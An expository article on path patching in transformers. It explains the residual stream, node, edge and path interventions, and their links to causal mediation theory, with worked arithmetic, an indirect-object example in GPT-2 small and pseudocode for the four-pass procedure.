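# Path patching and edge-level interventions in transformers

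## How transformer components communicate and what ordinary patching measures

Path patching is a technique for finding which parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, directly affect which other parts. The experimenter runs the model on a text, changes the signal that one part sends to another, holds the other routes fixed, and measures how the model's prediction changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to trace how one attention head influences another, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to arbitrary sets of routes. The way a transformer passes information between its layers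 makes the technique both possible and useful.

### The residual stream

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It keeps a vector at each position in the text. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that most early path-patching work studied, this vector has 768 entries. The vector starts as an embedding, which is the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

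After layer $\ell$ the stream at a given position is

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} a^{k,h} + m^{k}\Big),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a^{k,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $k$, and $m^{k}$ is the output of that layer's MLP (both explained below). A component, in what follows, is any one of these terms' sources: an attention head, an MLP layer or the token embedding, taken as a single unit that writes to the stream.

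Each component in the formula only adds to the sum, so whatever a head in layer 2 added is still a term when layer 11 takes its input. Every component therefore has a connection to every component in every later layer. A later component can cancel a term by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

The architecture guarantees a connection from each layer to later ones, but whether it carries anything that matters on a given text depends on the learned weights and the text, and has to be tested by experiment. A head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream and reads from subspaces just as small, so one head can easily read nothing that another writes. Elhage and colleagues describe the link between any two layers by multiplying the earlier layer's write matrix by the later layer's read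 matrix. If the product is close to zero, the later layer reads almost nothing of what the earlier one wrote.

### What heads and MLP layers read

Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all, and each head reads the stream in three ways. Writing $x_i$ for the (normalised) stream at position $i$, the head computes

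$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j,$$

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output at } i \;=\; W_O\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The query $q_i$ comes from the position where the head will write its output. The head compares it with a key $k_j$ from that position and from each earlier one, and the softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights say where the head "attends". It then takes a value $v_j$ from each position, mixes the values according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. ($d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 here.)

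An earlier component can therefore influence a head through its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Changing the queries or keys changes which positions the head attends to, while changing the values changes what information it copies from those positions. An experiment that lumps the three together can't show whether the earlier component affects where the head attends or what it copies.

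MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) work on one position at a time. Each layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. Because of the nonlinear step, an MLP layer's response to two upstream signals together may not equal the sum of its responses to each alone.

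Before any head or MLP layer reads the stream, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this step is linear, up to a constant shift, if $\sigma$ is treated as a constant. But $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream, so changing one component's output slightly rescales what the next head or MLP layer receives from all the others.

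After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $\sigma$ held constant, each logit is a sum with one term per component.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists variants of these components in newer models, including grouped-query attention and mixture-of-experts layers. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values. The mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3 send each token through a few of many small MLPs. Both kinds of layer still add their outputs to a residual stream, so the argument about connections also applies to them, although in grouped-query attention a "key input" belongs to a group of heads.

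### The model as a graph

A transformer can be treated as a computational graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as directed edges. A circuit is a subgraph made up of the components and edges that a researcher holds responsible for some behaviour. Even a small model has a large graph. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three edges, into the later head's query, key and value, for a total of 28,512 edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they also include the MLP layers, the embedding and the output. Their method kept 68 of these edges in a circuit for one simple task, which suggests how few edges may matter.

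Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. They can give each head a single node, give it a separate node at every token position, or use individual neurons as nodes. Conmy and colleagues point out that this choice determines which effects count as direct. If MLP layers are nodes in the graph, a signal that runs from a head through an MLP layer to the output is indirect. Wang and colleagues treated only attention heads as intermediaries, so they counted the same signal as direct.

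### The indirect-object task

Indirect object identification (IOI), the task that Wang and colleagues studied, has become a standard test case. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, rather than "John", the subject. It can do this by picking the name that occurs only once. The important positions are labeled S1 and S2, for the first and second occurrences of the subject ("John"), and END, for the last token ("to"), where the model makes its prediction.

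Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, each with the first two names in either order. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these names and words is one token long, so sentences from the same template line up position by position. This alignment matters because patching copies a vector from one text into the same position in another.

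They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56. The exponential of a logit difference is a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. Its average probability was only 49%, because many words other than names can follow "gave a drink to".

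The gap between those figures is one reason to prefer the logit difference. A component that raises the logits of all names equally will raise the probability of "Mary" but leave the logit difference unchanged, which is useful when studying the choice between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that the logit difference is close to linear in the residual stream, so partial contributions show up as partial changes. However, the difference also grows when only the wrong name's logit falls, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

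Besides the original prompt (the sentence above), patching needs a counterfactual prompt, a matched input that lacks the information the task depends on. Wang and colleagues kept the template and put in three unrelated random names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The grammar and the positions of the names stay the same, but Mary and John are gone, no name occurs twice, and there is no longer a single sensible answer. Since the names are random, the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" on such prompts should average about zero. Replacing everything in the model with its counterfactual value would therefore reduce the difference from 3.56 to about zero, and the effect of a smaller replacement can be judged against that drop.

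### Patching a node

The ordinary method is node patching, which replaces a component's whole output. Most of the literature calls it activation patching.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on the original prompt. When the computation reaches the head, put the stored output in place of the one it has just produced.
3. Let every later component compute as usual from the altered stream.
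4. Take the logit difference, still for "Mary" minus "John", and subtract it from the logit difference of the untouched run.

In symbols, with $x$ the original prompt and $x'$ the counterfactual one, the effect of head $h$ is

$$s(h) = \mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}\big(x\,[\,h \leftarrow h(x')\,]\big).$$

The researcher averages this over many pairs of prompts and repeats it for every head, which takes 144 patched runs per pair in GPT-2 small.

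Setting the head's output to zero would be simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. A counterfactual prompt is also more selective. If a head only registers that there is a name at some position, it produces much the same output on both prompts, so patching it has little effect on the prediction. The method therefore finds the heads that handle the difference between the two prompts, and a different counterfactual can pick out different heads.

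One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting outputs from the original prompt into a run on the counterfactual. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Putting a counterfactual value into the original run tests whether the head is necessary for the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the head's output is enough to restore that behaviour.

### One number for several routes

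Suppose that patching some head lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 2.56 (an invented figure). The head matters. What does it do?

The head may write the answer directly, by attending from END to "Mary" and copying the name into the stream, where the unembedding matrix turns it into a higher score for "Mary". Or its output may not resemble a name, but feed the query of a later head. With the counterfactual output in place, that later head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John" and copies a blend. An MLP layer may also convert the head's output into something that favours "Mary". All three give a drop of 1.0. So does a mixture in which the direct route accounts for a drop of 1.6 and some later head, reading the same signal, offsets 0.6 of it. The measured effect is the same because step 3 of the procedure recomputes everything downstream, so it covers every route from the head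 to the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that node patching does not distinguish. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts or partly cancels the signal. Patching A changes the output in both structures, and so does patching B. The structures differ in whether the edge from A to the output carries any signal, and node patching never changes that edge alone.

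Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on 500 indirect-object prompts. They made each counterfactual prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which flips the right answer, and restored each head's original output in the counterfactual run. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Measured by logit difference, the sweep detected three of the four heads that steer later heads' attention, but only one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. All the detected heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. That earlier work had also established which heads steer and which copy, a distinction that can't be determined from a head's score in the sweep. Zhang and Nanda concluded that recovering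 the full circuit takes both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

Some of the missing information is available without patching. Each logit is approximately a sum over components, so one can multiply a head's output by the unembedding vectors for the two names to find how much the head directly adds to the logit difference. This measures only the edge from the head to the logits. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 408 other edges, which lead to 12 MLP layers and to the queries, keys and values of 132 later heads. Node patching alters the signal on all of these edges at once. Path patching alters it on a chosen few, so it can show which route a head's effect travels through once the head is known to matter.

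## What changes when a node, an edge or a path is patched

The difference between patching a node, an edge and a path is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. The example here has a single number $x$ as input and two components. The first component computes $f_0(x)=2x$. The network adds that result to the input to get $A=f_0(x)+x$, which corresponds to the residual stream. The second component computes $f_1(A)=A^2$, and the output is $Y=f_1(A)+A$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a network of this shape as their running example, but they don't specify the two functions.

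Let the original input be 1 and the counterfactual input 0. On the original input, $f_0$ produces 2, $A$ is 3, $f_1$ produces 9 and the output is 12. On the counterfactual input all of these values are 0.

$A$ is a single number, but $f_0$ and the input both contribute to it, and $f_1$ and the output both read it. With a separate arrow from each contributor to each reader, the network has six edges. The input feeds $f_0$, $f_1$ and the output, $f_0$ feeds $f_1$ and the output, and $f_1$ feeds the output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call this the factorised view of a network in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Four paths lead from the input to the output: directly, through $f_0$ only, through $f_1$ only, and through $f_0$ and then $f_1$.

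### The three interventions

Write $u(x)$ for what component $u$ produces on the original input and $u(x')$ for what it produces on the counterfactual.

- Patching the node $u$ replaces $u(x)$ with $u(x')$ for every component that reads it.
- Patching the edge $u\to w$ replaces $u(x)$ with $u(x')$ only where $w$ reads it. The altered output of $w$ then reaches everything that reads $w$.
- Patching the path $u\to w_1\to w_2\to\dots\to Y$ makes the same replacement where $w_1$ reads $u$, but passes the altered output of $w_1$ only to $w_2$, and so on down the path. Any other reader of $w_1$ gets its original output.

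In a transformer, $w$ reads a sum, so patching an edge takes one subtraction and one addition. If $r_w$ is the residual stream that $w$ normally reads, the patched version is $r_w-u(x)+u(x')$.

Node, edge and path patching are network versions of the interventions that Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) define for causal graphs in general in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*. For sets of paths, they add the rule that no path in the set may be the beginning of another. Otherwise an intervention could assign a value of 0 along $f_0\to f_1$ and a value of 1 along $f_0\to f_1\to Y$, and the definition would not determine which value $f_1$ should use.

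Here is the arithmetic for the small network:

| What takes its value from input 0 | $f_1$ produces | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(2+1)^2=9$ | $9+3=12$ | 0 |
| Node $f_0$ | $(0+1)^2=1$ | $1+1=2$ | −10 |
| Edge $f_0\to f_1$ | $(0+1)^2=1$ | $1+3=4$ | −8 |
| Edge $f_0\to Y$ | $(2+1)^2=9$ | $9+1=10$ | −2 |
| Edge $f_1\to Y$ | 9, but $Y$ receives 0 | $0+3=3$ | −9 |
| Path $x\to f_1\to Y$ | $(2+0)^2=4$ | $4+3=7$ | −5 |
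| Path $x\to f_0\to f_1\to Y$ | $(0+1)^2=1$ | $1+3=4$ | −8 |

All the rows come from one formula. Give each of the four paths its own copy of the input, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do, and the output becomes

$$Y=(2x_3+x_2)^2+2x_1+x_0,$$

where $x_0$ goes straight to the output, $x_1$ goes through $f_0$ only, $x_2$ through $f_1$ only, and $x_3$ through both. Patching a path sets one of these copies to 0. Patching an edge sets the copy for every path that uses the edge, and patching a node sets the copy for every path that passes through the node. Node $f_0$ lies on the paths of $x_1$ and $x_3$, so patching it gives $1+0+1=2$.

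Two rows of the table agree because the edge $f_0\to f_1$ lies on only one path, whereas $f_1\to Y$ lies on two. In a real model, nearly every edge lies on a huge number of paths. If each of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers counts as one component, there are 325 edges and $2^{24}$ paths, or about 16.8 million. Miller and colleagues left full paths out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

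### When the effects add up

Patching the two edges out of $f_0$ one at a time changes the output by −8 and −2. Patching both together is the same as patching the node, which changes the output by −10, so here the separate effects add up exactly.

The two paths through $f_1$ don't behave this way. Patched singly they are worth −8 and −5, for a total of −13, but patching both changes the output by only −9. To see where the extra 4 comes from, expand the square on the original input:

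$$(f_0+x)^2=f_0^2+2f_0x+x^2=4+4+1.$$

The middle term needs both signals. Setting $f_0$ to 0 removes $4+4=8$, and setting the direct input to 0 removes $4+1=5$. Both figures include the middle 4, so adding 8 and 5 counts it twice.

The effects of patching the two edges out of $f_0$ add because their signals never meet inside a nonlinear function. Patching one edge changes what $f_1$ produces, patching the other changes the copy of $A$ that goes straight to the output, and the output is the sum of the two. In general, effects add when the signals meet only at a sum, but not necessarily when they meet earlier, inside a component that multiplies, squares or thresholds its input.

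The path $x\to f_1\to Y$ therefore has no single "contribution" to the output. Patching it first removes 5 from the output. Patching it after the path through $f_0$ removes only 1, because the middle term is already gone. Both values are correct, but they measure the path's effect under different conditions.

Transformers have many such meeting points, and the softmax in an attention head is a clear one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the underlying score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. In an invented example, two earlier heads each raise the score for "Mary" by 2.3 through a later head's query, and together they lift its attention weight from 1% to 50%. Patching either edge alone drops the weight to about 9%, a loss of 41 percentage points. Patching both drops it to 1%, a loss of 49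 points. The two single-edge losses add up to 82 points, which is more than the original weight of 50%.

Single patches can also understate what a pair of edges does. If a component needs only one of two signals but normally receives both over separate edges, patching either edge alone changes nothing, while patching both removes the behaviour. A list of edges ranked by their individual effects would leave out both.

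### Direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists needed to split effects by route long before anyone patched a transformer. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland gave the central definition in 1992. They asked questions such as how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure, and called the answer the pure direct effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl adopted their definition, renamed it the natural direct effect, and extended the idea to arbitrary sets of paths.

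Let $Z$ be a mediator, meaning a variable that lies between the cause and the outcome $Y$. Write $Y(a, Z(b))$ for the outcome when the cause has the value $a$ but the mediator has the value it would take if the cause were $b$. For a change from $x$ to $x'$,

$$\text{total}=Y(x',Z(x'))-Y(x,Z(x)),$$

$$\text{natural direct}=Y(x',Z(x))-Y(x,Z(x)),$$

$$\text{natural indirect}=Y(x,Z(x'))-Y(x,Z(x)).$$

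The direct effect is the change in the outcome when we change the cause but hold the mediator at its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when we leave the cause as it was but set the mediator to the value it would have taken if the cause had changed.

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because it is measured with aspirin held at the untreated level, which is none. What Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, which fixes aspirin at some dose chosen by the experimenter, would not be zero here. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the natural indirect effect is also zero, yet the treated patient recovers. The whole effect comes from combining the drug with aspirin, like the middle term of the square.

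Pearl proves a relation that holds even in such cases: the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the small network, with the value of $f_1$ as the outcome and $f_0$ as the mediator, moving the input from 1 to 0 has a total effect of −9, an indirect effect of −8 and a direct effect of −5. Starting from input 0 and setting only the direct input to 1 raises $f_1$ from 0 to 1, so the reverse direct effect is +1 and the total is −8 − 1 = −9. In a linear system, the reverse direct effect would be +5, the opposite of the forward one, so the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

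The same edge has an effect of 5 when an experimenter removes its signal from the original run, but an effect of 1 when they restore that signal to the counterfactual run. The nonlinearity causes this asymmetry, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn about.

The effect that node patching measures depends on what counts as the cause. If the cause is the change of prompt, patching a component measures the natural indirect effect of that change through the component. For $f_1$ this is −9, and the remaining direct effect, with $f_1$ held at 9, is −3. If the cause is the component's own output, patching it measures the total effect of that output. For $f_0$ this is −10, which combines a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of −8 through $f_1$. Node patching does not give the component's direct effect on the output in either case.

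### The recanting witness

To define an effect along a chosen set of paths, Pearl goes through the model's equations one by one. In each equation, the inputs that arrive along chosen edges may change, and the others keep their original values. In his example, a cause $X$ feeds $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ feeds $W$ and the outcome $Y$, and $W$ feeds $Y$. For the chosen path $X\to Z\to W\to Y$, $W$ must use the new value of $Z$ and the original value of $X$, while $Y$ must use the new value of $W$ and the original value of $Z$.

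If we substitute $f_0$ for $Z$ and $f_1$ for $W$, this is the path with an effect of −8 in the table. The small network has one extra edge, from input to output. Pearl pointed out that we cannot in general determine such an effect from population data, and he left open the question of which path-specific effects we can determine that way.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) solved the problem of identifying effects along particular causal paths. In the paper's example, the AIDS drug AZT causes pneumonia, which leads patients to take antibiotics, and headaches, which lead them to take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never received AZT, with everything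 else as usual.

That question requires pneumonia to have two values at once. Its direct effect on survival depends on the value it would have with AZT, while its effect on antibiotics depends on the value it would have without AZT. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because its value along one path contradicts its value along another. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value, the one without AZT.

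The recanting witness criterion is simple to check on a graph. A variable is a recanting witness if the chosen paths lead from the cause to it and on to the outcome, while another path from it to the outcome is switched off. Even a complete set of randomised experiments on the population cannot determine the effect along the chosen paths if the graph contains such a variable. The experiments can determine it if there is no recanting witness and the variables share no hidden causes.

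The proof rests on two populations that no experiment can tell apart. Suppose that each has three equally common types of patient, and that treatment affects some condition as follows (the medical setting is added here for illustration):

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, untreated | no | yes | yes |
| Population A, treated | yes | no | no |
| Population B, untreated | yes | yes | no |
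| Population B, treated | yes | no | no |

In both populations, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients have the condition, so a trial gives the same result in each. But treatment changes the condition of every patient in population A and of only one type of patient in population B. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness depends on how often the same person would have the condition both with and without treatment. Avin and colleagues construct an outcome whose probability under the path-specific intervention is 1 in one population and 5/6 in the other.

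Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen later put this result into a hierarchy. A node intervention is a special case of an edge intervention, one in which all the edges out of the node carry the same value. An edge intervention is in turn a special case of a path intervention, one in which all the paths that start with the same edge carry the same value. Each step up demands more of the data:

- The effects of node interventions follow from observational data together with assumptions that an ideal randomised trial could check, at least in principle.
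- Edge interventions that don't reduce to node interventions need further assumptions about how a person would respond under two conflicting treatments at once, which in general no trial can check.
- Path interventions that don't reduce to edge interventions stay out of reach even then, unless the researcher assumes something much stronger, such as linear equations with independent, normally distributed errors. The recanting witness belongs here.

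Statisticians have also questioned whether such quantities mean anything when nobody could carry out the experiment. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen advise using edge interventions only where one can imagine delivering a single component of the treatment. Their example is a nicotine-free cigarette, which could stand in for not smoking if smoking affected heart disease only through nicotine. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) bases its theory on experiments that researchers could perform in future trials, without reference to conflicting treatments. Its results are closely tied to those of the older theory except where there is a recanting witness.

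### Why a network escapes the problem

Pearl explains that measuring a natural effect in patients would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, but a patient who has been treated can no longer serve as an untreated one.

A trained network has no such history. An experimenter can run it on the original prompt, then on the counterfactual, then on the original again, and it computes the same function each time. In the small network, $f_0$ is a recanting witness for the path through $f_1$, because $f_1$ must receive the value 0 from it while the output receives 2. Two ordinary runs produce both values, so the experimenter can store them and send each where it is needed. Computing the −8 in the table required no statistical assumptions, and neither does computing the equivalent figure for a given pair of prompts in GPT-2. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen allow for this exception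 when they mention in passing that one might construct such joint responses for logic gates in a digital circuit.

The worry about meaning also largely disappears. The subtraction and addition given earlier send an attention head's signal to one reader and not the others, so nobody has to imagine a nicotine-free version of the head's output.

Patching the edge $f_0\to f_1$ still poses a problem of interpretation, because it puts the network in a state that no input can produce. In any unpatched run, $f_0$ is twice $x$, and $f_1$ and the output receive the same value of $A$. In the patched run, $f_1$ receives 1 while the output's direct copy of $A$ is 3. Patching the node also creates an impossible combination, with $f_0$ at 0 and the input at 1, but $f_1$ and the output still receive the same value of $A$.

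In this network, $f_1$ receives a number that an ordinary input could produce, since an input of 1/3 would also make $A$ equal to 1. But a transformer component receives a vector with hundreds of entries or more, and the patched vector may be unlike any it received in training. In the indirect-object task, patching one edge into a head's query can make the head compare a query computed partly from a sentence about Alice, Tom and Kate with keys from a sentence about Mary and John.

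Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a case where this affects the conclusion. Suppose a component computes $f_0(x)=-x$ and the output is $f_0(x)+x$, which is 0 for every input. If the original input is 1 and the patched values come from input 0, patching the direct path changes the output to −1, and patching the path through $f_0$ changes it to +1. Each path looks important by itself, but patching both leaves the output at 0. They conclude that the two paths together don't matter on these inputs. But the cancellation would be the main finding for someone studying how the network produces a constant output.

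They also recommend using the same counterfactual input for every path in a patch. If three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs, patching each output from a different prompt gives an average that may not match any prompt. Using a single counterfactual input keeps the replaced signals consistent with one another, though they can still conflict with the signals that weren't replaced.

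An edge's effect is an exact fact about the function the network computes, but only indirect evidence about what the network does without intervention. The evidence is stronger when the two prompts are similar, because the mixed state that patching creates is then close to states that occur on real prompts. It is also stronger when the receiving component responds almost linearly over the range between its inputs on the two prompts.

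### What papers mean by "path patching"

"Path patching" refers to several of these interventions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) defines it broadly enough to include most of them, as an intervention that restricts the routes by which a replacement can influence the measured result. The choice and number of routes vary from paper to paper.

Wang and colleagues count only attention heads as intermediaries. Their path patching patches together all the routes from one head to a chosen receiver that pass through no other head, and the change then spreads normally from the receiver onwards. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version patches complete paths from input to output, which Miller and colleagues call branches to distinguish them from edges. Other papers use "path patching" for patching a single edge. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path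 patching as an intervention on a specific path that leaves the rest of the network untouched. This description fits complete paths better than Wang and colleagues' procedure, in which everything after the receiver can change.

These differences can change the result substantially. Suppose someone reports the effect of $f_0$ on the output "by path patching". Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the effect is −2 if $f_1$ is an attention head, because the rule excludes the route through it, and −10 if $f_1$ is an MLP layer, because the rule includes that route. Patching single edges gives −2 in both cases.

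Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from the others in at least one respect, such as the type of component replaced or the source of the replacement value. Wang and colleagues' study appears under two headings because it used path patching to find the circuit and node ablation to test it. The choice between these methods affects the score a circuit receives.

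Some papers use the term "path patching" for a different intervention. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) uses it for node patching. It defines path patching as replacing a component's activation with its value on a counterfactual input, and it scores each head by replacing its activation without restricting which paths carry the change.

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related slip about node patching. It describes activation patching as measuring each component's "direct effect on the output" while all other components stay at their values from the original run. Following that description literally would mean freezing $f_1$ at 9, which gives −2 for $f_0$, its direct effect. Standard activation patching recomputes $f_1$ and gives −10.

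The distinction matters in practice for work like that of Tan and colleagues, who use interpretability methods to decide which heads of a language model should keep full attention and which can switch to a more efficient kind. A head that matters only because later heads use its output would have a direct effect close to zero. If heads were ranked by direct effect, it would be among the first to lose full attention, even if the model could not do the task without it.

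## Running path patching from one sender to chosen receivers

In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the experimenter picks one attention head as the sender. The receivers are the inputs of later components that are allowed to receive the sender's replacement value. The experimenter then runs the model four times to measure the sender's effect on the prediction through those receivers.

In this example, the sender is head 8.6 of GPT-2 small, and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at END, the last token. Heads are named by layer and then by number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 8.6 is in the ninth of 12 layers and 9.9 is in the tenth. Head 9.9 copies a name to the output, and Wang and colleagues found that 8.6 is one of four heads that steer the attention of such copying heads. The original prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the counterfactual prompt is the one about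 Alice, Tom and Kate.

### The four passes

- Pass A: run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of 8.6.
- Pass B: run the model on the original prompt, store the output of every head, and note the logit difference.
- Pass C: run the original prompt again. Give 8.6 its output from pass A and freeze every other head at its output from pass B, but let the MLP layers and layer norms compute as usual. When the run reaches layer 9, save the query that 9.9 computes from the altered stream.
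- Pass D: run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen and with 8.6 back to normal. Overwrite the query of 9.9 at END with the saved one, let everything after it respond, and read the logit difference.

Pass C serves only to work out one vector, the query that 9.9 would have if 8.6 had sent its counterfactual output and no other head had reacted. Let $s$ be the residual stream at END on the original prompt, just after the heads of layer 8 have written to it. With $a^{8.6}$ for the sender's output and $m^8$ for layer 8's MLP (including the layer norm in front of it), pass C computes

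$$\tilde s = s - a^{8.6}(x) + a^{8.6}(x'), \qquad \tilde q = W_Q\,\mathrm{LN}\big(\tilde s + m^8(\tilde s)\big).$$

The MLP reads the altered stream, so a signal that goes from 8.6 through this MLP to 9.9 counts towards the result. In pass D, head 9.9 then writes

$$W_O\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\tilde q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right) v_j$$

at END, where the keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ are the original ones. The head may therefore attend to different names, but what it would copy from each position stays the same. Every other component that reads 8.6 gets its original output, so the altered query is the only trace of the counterfactual prompt in pass D.

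Freezing makes no difference for this pair, because no heads lie between layers 8 and 9. If the receiver were the query of head 10.0, the 12 heads of layer 9 would lie in between, and all of them read what 8.6 writes. Freezing them would remove routes such as the one from 8.6 through 9.9 to 10.0.

In pseudocode, for any sender and any set of receivers:

```
path_patch(x, x_cf, sender, receivers):
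    cf   = head outputs on x_cf                 # pass A
    orig = head outputs on x                    # pass B
    base = logit difference on x

    run x with:                                 # pass C
        sender            <- cf[sender]
        every other head  <- orig[that head]
        MLPs, layer norms <- computed afresh
    for r in receivers:
        saved[r] = value of r in this run

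    run x with:                                 # pass D
        each r in receivers <- saved[r]
        everything else     <- computed afresh
    return base - logit difference of this run
```

Wang and colleagues' pseudocode repeats pass C for each receiver. A single run gives the same values, because each receiving head's frozen output replaces the output it would have computed from its new query. If the receiver is the final residual stream, pass D would only apply the last layer norm and the unembedding, so the experimenter can read the logits directly from pass C.

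*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the same four passes with a set of senders instead of one. Each sender takes its counterfactual output in pass C, so one can test several heads together when they may do the same job.

### Reading the number

Suppose the logit difference averages 3.56 in pass B and 3.20 in pass D (the second figure is invented, because Wang and colleagues patched the queries of the copying heads as a group). The effect is 0.36, or 10% of the original logit difference. The odds of "Mary" over "John" fall from about 35:1 to about 25:1 when the query of head 9.9 no longer receives the task information that head 8.6 normally supplies.

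The effect is positive if this route helps the model choose the right name and negative if it hinders that choice. Published plots often show the change in the logit difference instead, which has the opposite sign, so the most helpful heads have the most negative values.

A small effect can still be informative if its sign is unexpected. Merullo and colleagues studied Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and then asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of these questions correctly. When they patched the routes from three "inhibition" heads to the queries of the heads that copy the answer, the logit difference rose by about 1–3%. These inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name on the indirect-object task, but on Colored Objects they spread the suppressing signal over all the colours, including the right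 one. They then adjusted four heads so that this part of the model behaved more as it does on the indirect-object task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%.

An effect near zero may mean that the sender produces much the same output on both prompts, or that the difference barely affects the receiver. It may also mean that the query of 9.9 changes a great deal but later heads compensate, since pass D allows their outputs to change. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can record something closer to the receiver, such as 9.9's attention to each name in pass D. Wang and colleagues did this after patching all four steering heads at once, and found that the copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

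The size of the effect also depends on the counterfactual. If the counterfactual prompt uses three unrelated names, the output of head 8.6 contains no information about which of the original names occurred twice. Merullo and colleagues instead changed only the second mention of the subject, so that "Robert gave a ring to" became "Matthew gave a ring to" and the right answer flipped. The sender's output then favours the wrong name. Replacing everything in the model would reverse the logit difference instead of bringing it to zero, so effects measured with the two kinds of counterfactual are not on the same scale.

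### Choosing the receiver

The choice of receiver determines what the sender is able to change:

| Receiver | What the altered signal can change |
|---|---|
| Query of a head at position $i$ | How the head divides its attention when it writes to $i$ |
| Key of a head at position $j$ | How much attention $j$ gets from $j$ itself and from later positions |
| Value of a head at position $j$ | What the head copies from $j$ |
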